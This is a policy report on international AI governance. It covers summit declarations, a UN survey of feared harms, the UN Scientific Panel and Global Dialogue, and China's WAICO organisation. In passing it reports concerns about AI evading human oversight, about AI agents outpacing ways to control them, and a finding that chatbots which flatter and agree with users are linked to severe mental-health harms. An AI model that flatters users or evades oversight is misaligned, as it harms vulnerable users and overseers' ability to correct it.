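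Delegates had little time to prepare. The UN's Scientific Panel released its preliminary report on Wednesday 1 July, and the Dialogue that was to discuss it opened the following Monday. A government with a technical institute could hand the report to its own experts, but a diplomat covering AI along with trade and health would have had two full working days and a weekend to read it.

Specialist staff are probably the hardest of these to acquire. In 2024 the more established safety institutes each had 20 to 30 people and a budget of around $10 million a year, according to CSIS, while Britain's had about £50 million. Britain's budget has since risen to £66 million. Even Germany, with one of the world's largest economies, took more than two years after signing the Seoul Statement to approve an institute, which began by drawing on two existing agencies. Pralle and colleagues doubt that ordinary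 German public-sector pay can attract the experts the institute needs, and poorer governments are competing for the same people.

Money for travel is easier to provide than technical expertise. The UN climate talks have a trust fund that helps developing countries send delegates, although the comparison is limited because the talks are older and far larger than any AI forum. The fund pays for a few people, who can't be in every room when negotiators meet in parallel. A similar fund for AI meetings would get more officials to Geneva, but it wouldn't give them anyone at home to check a technical claim.

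Some countries are absent for reasons other than poverty. In July 2025, two places on the safety report's panel were awaiting a nominee, one from the Philippines and one from Australia.

### What experts outside the West worried about

If membership affects the agenda, people from the excluded regions would probably have different concerns. At the request of the United Nations Advisory Body, the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy ran a survey on this from 13 to 25 May 2024. The 348 respondents came from 68 countries. Half were nationals of countries in the UN's Western European and Others Group, including 72 Americans. Of the others, 67 were from Africa, 63 from Asia-Pacific, 30 from Latin America and the Caribbean and 13 from Eastern Europe.

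The respondents rated how concerned they were that each of 14 kinds of harm would become substantially worse within 18 months, from 1 (not concerned) to 5 (very concerned). The last column uses unrounded scores, so it can differ by 0.01 from the other two.

| Harm | Western | Other | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate AI information in critical fields | 3.53 | 3.88 | +0.35 |
| Unintended autonomous actions by AI systems | 2.95 | 3.28 | +0.34 |
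| Companies' use of AI that harms customers | 3.54 | 3.83 | +0.29 |
| Discrimination | 3.79 | 3.98 | +0.20 |
| Harm to workers | 3.36 | 3.54 | +0.18 |
| States' use of AI in armed conflict | 4.03 | 4.20 | +0.17 |
| Human rights violations | 3.70 | 3.86 | +0.16 |
| Violation of intellectual property | 3.49 | 3.62 | +0.13 |
| Unequal control and ownership of AI | 4.06 | 4.14 | +0.08 |
| Environmental harm | 3.51 | 3.57 | +0.06 |
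| Malicious use by non-state actors | 4.00 | 4.05 | +0.05 |
| States' use of AI that harms individuals | 3.80 | 3.85 | +0.05 |
| Unintended interactions between AI systems | 3.04 | 2.98 | −0.06 |
| Damage to the integrity of information | 4.28 | 4.13 | −0.15 |

Respondents from outside the West were slightly more concerned than Western respondents about 12 of the 14 harms. Both groups ranked malicious use by non-state actors fourth and the two kinds of unintended behaviour at the bottom. The survey therefore gives little support to the idea that only the West worried about loss of control, a main subject at Bletchley. Non-Western respondents were more worried about unintended autonomous actions, although neither group thought them urgent in 2024.

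Gender divided the respondents more than region did. Women gave higher scores than men for every harm, and for ten of the 14 harms this gap was wider than the gap between Western and other respondents. The gender gap was 0.63 for human rights violations. Inviting more women to a forum could change the range of concerns more than doubling the number of countries would.

Differences between individual regions were larger. African respondents rated the use of AI in armed conflict at 4.45 on average, their highest rating for any harm and well above the Western average of 4.03. The major initiatives gave this subject little space. Asia-Pacific respondents were less concerned about AI harms overall than Western respondents.

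These results are suggestive at best. The organisers invited people from their own networks and asked respondents to suggest others, so the sample doesn't represent any region's population, or even its experts. Of the 173 respondents from outside the West, 38 lived in a Western country. Respondents also answered for themselves, and governments may want something quite different in negotiations.

### Governments put capacity-building first

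The consultations before the Global Dialogue come closer to showing governments' own priorities. They lasted six months and drew over 1,500 written submissions. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only type of participant to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Capacity-building means help with the skills, computing power, data and institutions that a country needs to use and govern AI.

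This fits the Advisory Body's complaint that selective forums had neglected such help. It also suggests that admitting more governments would shift a forum's agenda in a predictable direction, while admitting more civil society groups could shift it the opposite way. Campaigners for wider participation often ask forums to admit more of both groups.

A government that ranks safety second may still care about it a great deal. Some of what governments call capacity-building is also safety work, because a country needs trained staff before it can assess a frontier model. The ranking combines replies from all the governments that responded, so it can't show whether poorer states wanted help and richer ones agreed to it, or whether they all had the same priority.

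### Severe risks in the four summit texts

The summit declarations show what governments agreed to publish as the series grew. The comparison below covers whether each declaration describes severe risks, calls for testing, and includes thresholds, which are levels of risk or capability at which a developer would have to add safeguards or stop.

| Text | States endorsing | Severe risks | Testing | Thresholds |
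|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 | Possible catastrophic harm, with particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology | Frontier developers have a strong responsibility to test their systems | None |
| Seoul (ministers), 2024 | 27 | Help with chemical or biological weapons, and AI that evades human oversight | Support for evaluation and for safety institutes' work | A plan to identify them |
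| Paris, 2025 | 57 | None described; a reference to the earlier summits' work on safety | No new call | None |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 90 | None | A voluntary collection of shared tools and benchmarks | None |

The ministers in Seoul went furthest, saying they intended to work with companies and others on thresholds for severe risk and to develop proposals before the Paris summit. The Paris statement contains no such proposals. It commends the earlier summits for advancing cooperation on safety and notes the voluntary commitments made there, then discusses access, work and energy.

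The declaration from the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi says that understanding "the potential security aspects" of AI remains important, but it doesn't name any. It contains no request for companies to test models before release.

Companies have continued to work on thresholds. Bengio and colleagues found that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how they plan to manage risks as their models improve. Because there is no agreed text, each company sets its own limits, and countries without a frontier developer have less say than they would have had under the Seoul plan.

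### Whether wider membership weakened the safety content

The safety content shrank as the list of signatories grew, but the order of events makes that growth a poor explanation for most of the decline. It could plausibly explain some of it, because a text that needs the support of 90 governments, including China, Iran, Russia and the United States, will tend to lose whatever any of them strongly dislikes.

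The largest loss came between the Seoul and Paris summits. Most of the states that signed for the first time in Paris belonged to the EU, whose AI Act already put legal duties on developers of the most capable models. These states probably did not insist on removing a promise to discuss thresholds.

The change of agenda probably caused the longer guest list, rather than the reverse. In 2024, months before the Paris meeting, CSIS observed that the series was moving from safety towards adoption and innovation, and that safety would reportedly be one of five topics in Paris. As hosts, France and India each chose a broad subject for their own reasons and then invited countries to suit it.

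India's government knew about severe risks. Its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, singled out thresholds for dangerous capabilities as a practical approach in his foreword to the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. He also wrote that for India and the Global South, safety was closely tied to inclusion and institutional readiness. The declaration his government produced that month discusses access and skills at length but omits the thresholds.

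American policy is another possible explanation for the shift away from safety. The Trump administration took office three weeks before the Paris summit and refused to sign its declaration, even though the text contained little on safety. It endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later, and might well have refused if the text had included a passage on severe risks. But CSIS had noticed the shift before the administration took office, so American policy probably reinforced a change already under way.

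The network of safety institutes also dropped "safety" from its name, after the American institute had done the same. New members cannot have caused the change, because the network had the same ten members throughout. The British announcement attributes the network's new focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and American preferences may have played a part. The *International AI Safety Report* moved the other way with nearly the same group of nominating countries. Its 2026 edition left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, which the first edition had covered, to concentrate on risks at the frontier.

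Company interests explain less, because large developers did not oppose government testing as such. In October 2024 Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that urged the US Congress to give the American safety institute a basis in law. Large developers do have an interest in keeping testing voluntary, which may help explain the New Delhi wording on "industry-led" measures. But all four declarations are voluntary, including the two that describe severe risks.

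Wider membership probably limited what the New Delhi summit could agree on, because so many rivals had to accept the same text. The hosts' choice of subject better explains the earlier and larger change. India changed the series far more by hosting a summit than it had by attending three, whereas Kenya and Rwanda endorsed all four main texts without a comparable effect. None of the 118 states has hosted a summit, and Switzerland will host the next one in Geneva in 2027.

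## The UN panel and the UN dialogue open to all states

None of the 118 countries has hosted an AI summit, but one of them, El Salvador, co-chaired the first session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. All 193 member states can attend the Dialogue. They also vote on who sits on the Scientific Panel, 40 experts whose findings the Dialogue discusses. The Dialogue and the Panel began as recommendations in the Advisory Body's 2024 report, and governments have done more to carry out these two than the other five.

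### Two resolutions and the Global Digital Compact

The General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, adopted two resolutions on AI before the Advisory Body finished its work, but neither set up an institution. The United States proposed the first, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, which was adopted on 21 March 2024. China proposed the second, on capacity-building, which was adopted on 1 July.

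UN members went further in the Global Digital Compact, a framework for cooperation on digital technology that they adopted by consensus on 22 September 2024. In it they decided to create a scientific panel and start a dialogue. The Advisory Body had launched its final report only three days earlier, so diplomats must have settled most of the Compact before they could read the report. But they already knew some of its proposals. ITU's *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*, which reproduces part of the Compact, refers to the Advisory Body's idea of a global fund.

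The Compact left open who would sit on the panel and how the dialogue would work. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations on these points, which produced *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), or resolution 79/325. The UN General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 26 August 2025.

Iraq spoke that day for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN. Its delegate said the bloc had shown "considerable flexibility" but had not compromised on capacity-building, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The United States let the resolution pass, though it could have forced a vote, as it did the same morning on a text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states. Six months later, the United States objected strongly to the Panel.

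### What became of the seven recommendations

| Recommendation | What the Advisory Body proposed | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | An annual report, quarterly digests and extra reports on new risks | Created, with one annual report and optional briefs |
| Policy dialogue | Two meetings a year, where states could also report serious AI incidents | Created, with one meeting a year and no mention of incidents |
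| Standards exchange | A register of definitions and of standards for evaluating AI | Not in resolution 79/325 |
| Capacity development network | Linked centres that offer training, computing power and data | Taking shape, with centres nominated in more than 20 countries |
| Global fund | Money and donated resources for countries that lack computing power, data and skills | Proposed at up to $3 billion |
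| Global data framework | Common principles and model agreements for AI training data | Not in resolution 79/325, though a separate UN working group discusses data governance |
| AI office | A small office reporting to the Secretary-General | A UN office for digital technologies in general |

The Compact had called only for a proposal for an office on digital cooperation, according to a presentation from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. The General Assembly gave the Panel and the Dialogue no new budget for staff and told the Secretary-General to support them "within existing resources and mandates".

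The United Nations Advisory Body had wanted the Dialogue to begin with risk thresholds and companies' safety frameworks. In resolution 79/325, the General Assembly listed seven topics for the Dialogue, the first of which is safe, secure and trustworthy AI, but it didn't mention thresholds. The summits had already dropped that subject after Seoul.

The Advisory Body did not recommend an international AI agency. It judged that the case for a body with powers to monitor and enforce "has not been made thus far" and found little interest among governments in an expensive new organisation. It named developments that might change this, such as AI systems that nobody can control or signs of superintelligence, and suggested that the Panel commission research on the question. The General Assembly did not assign the Panel that task, although the Panel's mandate is broad enough to include it.

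### A global fund without committed money

The Advisory Body did not specify an amount for the fund in its recommendation and elsewhere called it "relatively modest". Governments were even more cautious in the Compact, asking the Secretary-General for "innovative voluntary financing options", which committed nobody to pay.

The UN Secretary-General's *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) suggests an initial $1 billion to $3 billion for a fund. The report sorts countries into five tiers, and the fund would help a group of countries move up from the lowest tier within two to four years. Most countries in that tier have no national AI strategy, few experts, and unreliable electricity and internet connections. Countries one tier up have some computing equipment in universities or government, a small pool of specialists, and the ability to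 "participate effectively in international dialogues on AI governance".

This makes the fund more relevant to exclusion than its title suggests. If the tiers are right, an open seat is of limited use to the poorest countries until someone pays for training and equipment. In 2024, 59% of all UN members and 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

Governments and charitable foundations would provide most of the money. Large technology companies could also agree to donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. The Secretary-General compares this with a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. That is only about $130 million a year, and at that rate it would take more than seven years to raise $1 billion.

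At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Guterres called for a $3 billion fund (UN Geneva, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026). Seven months later, *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South* (Schoemaker, 2026) still described the fund as proposed.

### How the UN chose 40 experts

The Scientific Panel's members serve as individuals, so a government can nominate an expert but can't send a representative. Resolution 79/325 sets out the procedure:

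1. The Secretary-General publishes selection criteria and an open call. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their independence.
2. He recommends 40 people on the basis of their expertise, their range of disciplines, and geographical and gender balance. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer, and none can work for the UN.
3. The General Assembly appoints them for three years.
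4. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

The call for candidates closed on 31 October 2025, according to IISD's *UN Drives Global Cooperation on AI Governance* (2025). Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that more than 2,600 people were candidates. Tanner and colleagues write that the search covered 140 countries and that the 40 members come from all five UN regions. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who also leads the *International AI Safety Report*, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

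The General Assembly asked for "balanced geographic representation" but set no regional quotas. The limit of two members per nationality matters more for the largest AI powers, because American and Chinese researchers could otherwise fill much of a panel chosen for expertise alone. The panel has 40 members, so at least 153 member states have no national on it, unless some members hold two nationalities.

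Experts from any country could apply to the UN Panel, whereas the advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report* is still based on the guest list for the Bletchley summit. But governments on that list have nominees who can comment on drafts of the report, and no government has such a nominee at the UN. Governments can give their views on the UN Panel's work in the General Assembly, but the resolution doesn't let them approve or amend its reports.

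### The vote on the Panel's members

The General Assembly usually makes such appointments without a vote, but in February 2026 the United States asked for one on the list of 40. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

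The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The Panel has no power to regulate, so the objection applies slightly better to the Dialogue, though only to what the Dialogue might become.

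Few governments agreed. US allies in Europe and Asia voted for the list, as did Russia and China, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper. Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained because of one member, a Russian nominee who it said helped manage a leading state-owned bank.

Paraguay and Tunisia are both among the 118 countries outside the selective forums, yet neither voted for the universal one. Another 72 members did not vote, so the 117 votes in favour were an overwhelming majority of those cast but only 61% of the membership. Delegations miss votes for many reasons, so absence is poor evidence of opposition.

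Even the supporters wanted different things from the Panel. China asked it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Britain urged the Panel's members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those rules.

### What the Panel found in its first report

The members' terms began on 12 February 2026 and their preliminary report came out on 1 July, less than five months later. Its 59 pages cover seven areas, from the science of AI to child safety and governance. According to Tanner and colleagues, the main findings include the following:

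- The amount of software work that AI agents can complete is doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control them lag behind.
- Policymakers need scientific evidence, but if they wait for conclusive proof they may miss the chance to act.
- The gap between countries comes from unequal capacity to influence how AI develops, as well as from unequal access to it.
- Chatbots that flatter and agree with their users have links to severe mental health harms.

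The Panel also warned that countries will not share AI's benefits fairly unless governments invest in infrastructure, skills and cooperation, as Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance, Investment* reports. In announcing the Panel's report, the United Nations added that the evidence governments rely on often conflicts and does not necessarily reflect local conditions. This is a particular problem for countries with no institute of their own to test claims.

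The report contains no policy recommendations. Bengio and Ressa argued that making them would politicise the Panel's work, and the General Assembly had already asked for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". A government without specialists therefore gets a free assessment of the evidence but has to work out for itself what to do.

Officials and researchers who discussed the report with Tanner and colleagues in July noticed that it raised many of the same issues as the *International AI Safety Report*, including biological risks and disruption to jobs. Some saw this as a sign of convergence. The overlap is weaker confirmation than it would be if the two groups were unconnected, because Bengio has a leading role in both.

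#### Doubts about the Panel's independence

A week after the Panel's preliminary report came out, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues published *The UN scientific panel on AI's preliminary report does not establish its independence* in Tech Policy Press. Dignum had served on the Advisory Body that recommended creating the Panel, so she was not an opponent of the idea.

Panel members must disclose conflicts of interest when they are nominated and throughout their terms, but the resolution does not require the UN to publish these disclosures. The General Assembly also encouraged companies, governments and foundations to support the Panel and the Dialogue with voluntary contributions. The UN must make these contributions public, but a panel that assesses AI companies' products could still depend partly on those companies' money.

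These weaknesses in the safeguards don't prove that anyone influenced the report. The procedures Britain asked for would help more than further assurances that members serve in a personal capacity, because they would let outsiders check how the Panel reached its conclusions and whether any members disagreed.

### What the Dialogue can and cannot do

Resolution 79/325 describes the Global Dialogue as a platform for governments and others to discuss cooperation and share what they have learned. The Dialogue lasts at most two days a year, alternates between Geneva and New York, and takes place alongside an existing UN meeting. The programme includes a session for ministers, thematic discussions and a presentation by the Scientific Panel.

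The president of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each session, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards. Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia were the co-chairs in 2026. Co-chairing gave a country that belonged to none of the forums the Advisory Body counted a chance to shape an agenda, which endorsing a finished declaration does not provide.

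The co-chairs' summary is also the only document the first session had to produce. Governments didn't negotiate it or vote on it, so it doesn't commit them to anything. The Dialogue can't make rules, investigate an accident or require a company to test a model. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) criticise the Dialogue for having no authority to turn discussion into enforceable commitments. They want it to work towards mandatory disclosure by frontier companies and enforceable limits, but the General Assembly would first have to give it a very different mandate.

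The General Assembly limited both the Panel and the Dialogue to civilian uses of AI. The Dialogue therefore does not close the gap on armed conflict that the Advisory Body found in the selective forums, even though it is open to every state. Guterres again called for controls on autonomous weapons in his opening speech in Geneva, but the delegates had no mandate to discuss them.

### Geneva, July 2026

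Delegations from 163 countries attended the dialogue's first session on 6 and 7 July, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers and representatives of more than 1,000 organisations.

*Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, gives a higher count, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. The counts may differ because one used registrations and the other attendance, or because one included visitors to the neighbouring AI events. The UN's own figure of 163 is the best available.

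About 30 UN member states stayed away from the Geneva session, although Tanner and colleagues describe it as the first AI forum where all 193 sat at the same table. Attendance was still much higher than at any earlier AI meeting in this series of forums; about 118 countries went to New Delhi. Even if all 75 states in the UN body's seven initiatives came to Geneva, more than 80 delegations must have come from the 118 states in none of them, which is over two-thirds of that group.

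The co-chairs had also consulted widely beforehand. More than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, according to Aneja and Gupta, and civil society groups sent more than any other type of participant.

The discussions covered AI's opportunities, the gap between countries, safety, and human rights. Guterres proposed a pledge on child safety and guaranteed access to AI for developing countries. Participants at Tanner and colleagues' July meeting disagreed about the result. Some thought Geneva was the first real opportunity for Global South governments to influence the direction of AI governance, while others found the discussion too abstract.

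#### A low-level American delegation

The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office. She stressed adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. The European Commission sent Roberto Viola, its director-general for digital policy, who warned against a race to the bottom.

The United States sent only a junior delegation to the dialogue. Aneja and Gupta overstate this as the "absence of the United States", but the effect was similar, because most frontier developers are American and the delegation could promise nothing on their behalf or on Washington's. Countries that had waited years for a forum of their own could speak there as equals, but they could not get answers from senior officials of the government with the most influence over frontier AI.

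#### A selective commission within the UN system

In the same weeks, the ITU, which runs the AI for Good summit in Geneva, helped to launch the AI for Good Global Commission. Its roughly 44 members include heads of state and government, leaders of UN agencies, and executives from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Tanner and colleagues. Most governments have no seat, though the leaders of Kazakhstan, Namibia and Togo, all among the 118, are members. The commission's stated priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline.

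### Four areas of emerging agreement

López and Tammsaar published their 18-page summary on 8 September 2026. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the four areas in which they saw "emerging convergence":

- AI could do much for development and for people's lives, provided governments weigh its risks and build countries' capacity as well as giving them access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so closing them will take sustained investment and cooperation.
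- Developers and governments should respect human rights at every stage of an AI system's life, and protect children in particular.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is well placed to bring everyone together because all states belong to it.

The second point reflects what governments had ranked first in the consultations. The fourth is partly the UN's argument for its own forum. None of the four points covers testing frontier models or the catastrophic risks that the Bletchley Declaration described. Safety was one of the four themes in Geneva, but the co-chairs did not find enough common ground to list it separately.

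Delegations may also agree less on human rights than the summary suggests. The EJIL: Talk! article reviews the statements they made in Geneva. The Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and neither did Türkiye or Japan. The EU, Australia and Uruguay all called for AI grounded in international human rights law. Uruguay did so only in its own statement, not in the one it had delivered for the Group of 77.

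Leaving human rights out of a short speech does not amount to opposing them, and all of these governments had accepted human rights as a topic when they adopted resolution 79/325. Japan left them out too, which makes it hard to describe this as a split between rich and poor countries. Still, the omissions suggest that human rights are not a priority for many of the governments that gained a seat. According to the article, access to AI is the one recurring theme on which the Dialogue could produce commitments.

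The agreement leaves most of what a negotiation would cover unsettled. The co-chairs noted that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

### New York, September 2026

AI was a prominent subject when world leaders met at the UN two weeks after the summary came out. Khalilur Rahman, the Bangladeshi foreign minister who chaired the debate, said 128 delegations had raised it, compared with only five delegations four years earlier (Reuters, in Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance*, 2026).

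If each delegation represents a state, about two-thirds of the UN's members now talk about AI at its most important annual meeting. This weakens the explanation that most of the 118 governments outside the initiatives had no interest in AI. That explanation could still hold for 2023 and 2024, when the initiatives in the count were looking for support and fewer governments were paying attention. Mentioning AI in a leader's speech also takes far fewer resources than employing an official who can follow technical negotiations.

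The Security Council held its own session on AI that week, where Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both urged governments to cooperate. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, said that developing countries could not remain "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". She also objected to these countries being given standards they had too little say in writing.

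Her country has signed none of the texts the Advisory Body counted and neither of the later summit declarations, so the description fits it exactly. Rahman asked who designs AI, who benefits, who bears the risks and who answers for harm. Bangladesh was also among the 118 countries, though it endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February.

President Trump, by contrast, dismissed concerns about AI risks as a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy". His administration's policy has been less dismissive, since his June 2026 order sets up a classified process for designating certain frontier models and a voluntary framework for early government access to them. But his remarks matter for the UN because only the Security Council can impose binding measures on all states, and the United States can veto them.

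### A second session, but no promise of a third

The Dialogue will meet again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. On 16 October 2026 the president of the General Assembly appointed its co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea. South Korea has hosted an AI summit, belongs to the network of safety institutes and is in five of the Advisory Body's seven initiatives, while Saint Kitts and Nevis is in none of them.

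Williams and Cha have a harder task than their predecessors, López and Tammsaar. Under resolution 79/325, they must hold consultations in which governments "agree on common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance. López and Tammsaar could describe disagreements in their own summary, but governments will have to accept the wording of the common understandings. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) warns that universal membership, which gives the forum its legitimacy, also makes agreement on substance harder. The United States now calls the whole process an overreach, so it may resist even general wording.

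Any common understandings will go into a review of the Global Digital Compact, due in September 2027. The General Assembly may also use the review to decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. In 2025, the Assembly said the Dialogue would meet annually, but it made arrangements only for 2026 and 2027. Tanner and colleagues say the Dialogue is mandated to meet only once more. The Panel's members have terms that run until February 2029. If the Dialogue ended, they would lose the meeting where they are supposed to present their annual report, though they could still brief the General Assembly.

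The scope of the review is also unsettled. The president of the General Assembly appoints the diplomats who will run it, and a new Secretary-General takes office on 1 January 2027. Schoemaker, who works at a research centre of the United Nations University, wants the review to examine the G7 code, the network of safety institutes and other selective arrangements as well as the Compact's own promises. He argues that the review is the only place where all the countries affected by these arrangements could judge them together. A narrower review would check only the Compact, paragraph by paragraph.

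Schoemaker also wants more support for ministries that lack the staff to form a position or the money to send anyone. In 2025 the General Assembly encouraged voluntary contributions to pay for travel by representatives of developing countries. The countries that most need the Dialogue to continue may therefore depend on other governments and companies to pay for their travel to the talks on its future.

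The Center on International Cooperation reported on 12 November 2026 that the Panel had started to publish shorter briefs on single subjects. The subjects planned in July were the environment, child safety and how well different methods of governing AI work. The brief on governance methods could give governments in New York some evidence on whether voluntary codes and declarations have changed what companies do.

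## Groupings led by China, the United States and regional bodies

The UN gives every country a seat at the Global Dialogue, but it has no money committed to the training and computing power that governments ranked as their top priorities. China and the United States now lead groups that offer some of this help to members. China's group, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), has attracted 28 of the 118 states that were in none of the UN body's seven initiatives, one fewer than the New Delhi declaration added.

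### What WAICO's founding agreement sets up

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement there on 16 July 2026. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. WAICO is outside the UN system, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), although Guterres attended the ceremony.

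The fullest English summary of the agreement is *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China. Under the agreement, a council makes decisions and a secretariat in Shanghai carries them out. The council can also set up working groups and admit non-members as observers.

SESEC's summary gives no voting rule, and WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance when SESEC wrote it. If the council decides by majority, the other members could outvote China. If it decides by consensus, any member could block a proposal, whether Laos, Lesotho or China. Until the council begins work, nobody can say how much influence a small member will have.

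Any state can join WAICO, according to SESEC, whereas most outsiders can join the Council of Europe's convention only if every party agrees. WAICO's open membership seems to work in practice, since eight more countries signed within about two weeks.

WAICO has three priorities:

- Build members' AI capacity through training, joint research and exchanges on policy.
- Match countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, and support open-source development.
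- Help the UN carry out the Global Digital Compact and its development goals.

RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states, also lists harmonising technical standards among the organisation's main functions. One aim of the agreement is to reduce AI's risks, but none of the published tasks involves testing frontier models or setting limits on them.

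WAICO is not fully operating yet. The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, making China the first founding member to approve it, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

### The countries that signed

The eight later signatures came on 30 and 31 July, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The table sorts the 37 countries on SESEC's list by UN regional group and compares them with the 118 countries.

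| UN group | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30–31 July | Among the 118 |
|---|---|---|---|
| African | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo | 10 of 13 |
| Asia-Pacific | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam | 13 of 15 |
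| Eastern European | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia | 1 of 4 |
| Latin American and Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica | 4 of 5 |
| Western European and Others | None | None | 0 |
| **All** | **29** | **8** | **28 of 37** |

The nine that were already in at least one of the UN body's initiatives are Brazil, China, Georgia, Indonesia, Kenya, Russia, Senegal, Serbia and South Africa. By November EconoTimes counted 38 founding members but did not name the new one. If it is one of the 118, the number from that group is now 29.

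Twelve of the 28 had also endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The other 16 had endorsed neither that text nor the Paris statement, so counting WAICO as well would reduce the number of states outside all these initiatives from 87 to 71. The 16 include Belarus, the only Eastern European state among the 87. Thirty-two of the remaining 71 are African.

SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 members account for nearly half the world's territory and population. Their share of the population is closer to 40% according to recent figures, and more than two-fifths of those people live in China.

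### How well WAICO meets developing countries' demands

CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, presents WAICO as a response to the Global South's call to close the digital divide. The UN consultations showed that this demand is real, and WAICO lists capacity-building first. The number of signatures from the 118 also supports China's account, though not very strongly, because signing has so far required little of these countries.

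Many governments attended but did not sign. The conference that followed the ceremony drew officials from 102 countries and international organisations, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Thailand's prime minister attended, but Thailand was not among the July signatories.

Tanner and colleagues report that experts they met a week after the ceremony described WAICO as more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments, with few high-level signatories, no Western participants and few African ones.

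The remark about Africa is misleading. Ten of the 29 founders, or 34%, were African, while African states make up 28% of the UN's members. Three more African states signed later, bringing WAICO's African membership to 13, compared with 12 African endorsers of the New Delhi declaration and three African members of the Hiroshima Friends Group. The speakers may have meant that most African states did not join, which is true. Egypt, Nigeria and Rwanda, all active in other AI forums, did not sign in July.

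The remark about rank is partly right. Deputy prime ministers of Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan signed on 16 July, which is fairly senior representation for a technical organisation. Of the eight later signatories, only Brunei and Togo sent ministers, and the other six signed through their embassies in China.

The complaint about commitments has the most evidence. Xi Jinping promised 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, according to China Economic Review. If the 134 countries of the Group of 77 shared these equally, each could train about 37 people, more than a typical safety institute employed in 2024. But the courses may teach people to use AI rather than to test it. China, not WAICO, made the pledge, and Xi addressed it to developing countries in general, so a country may not need to join WAICO to benefit.

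China's other offers at the conference also went beyond WAICO's members. BRICS Africa Channel's *2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* reports a plan to give 30 countries access to MAZU, an AI-based weather-warning system.

Members have been vague about what they expect. Ethiopia's technology ministry said that joining reflected the country's "growing commitment" to AI, digital transformation and international cooperation on technology, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). Xinhua's report of the statement mentions no funding, computing power or training places.

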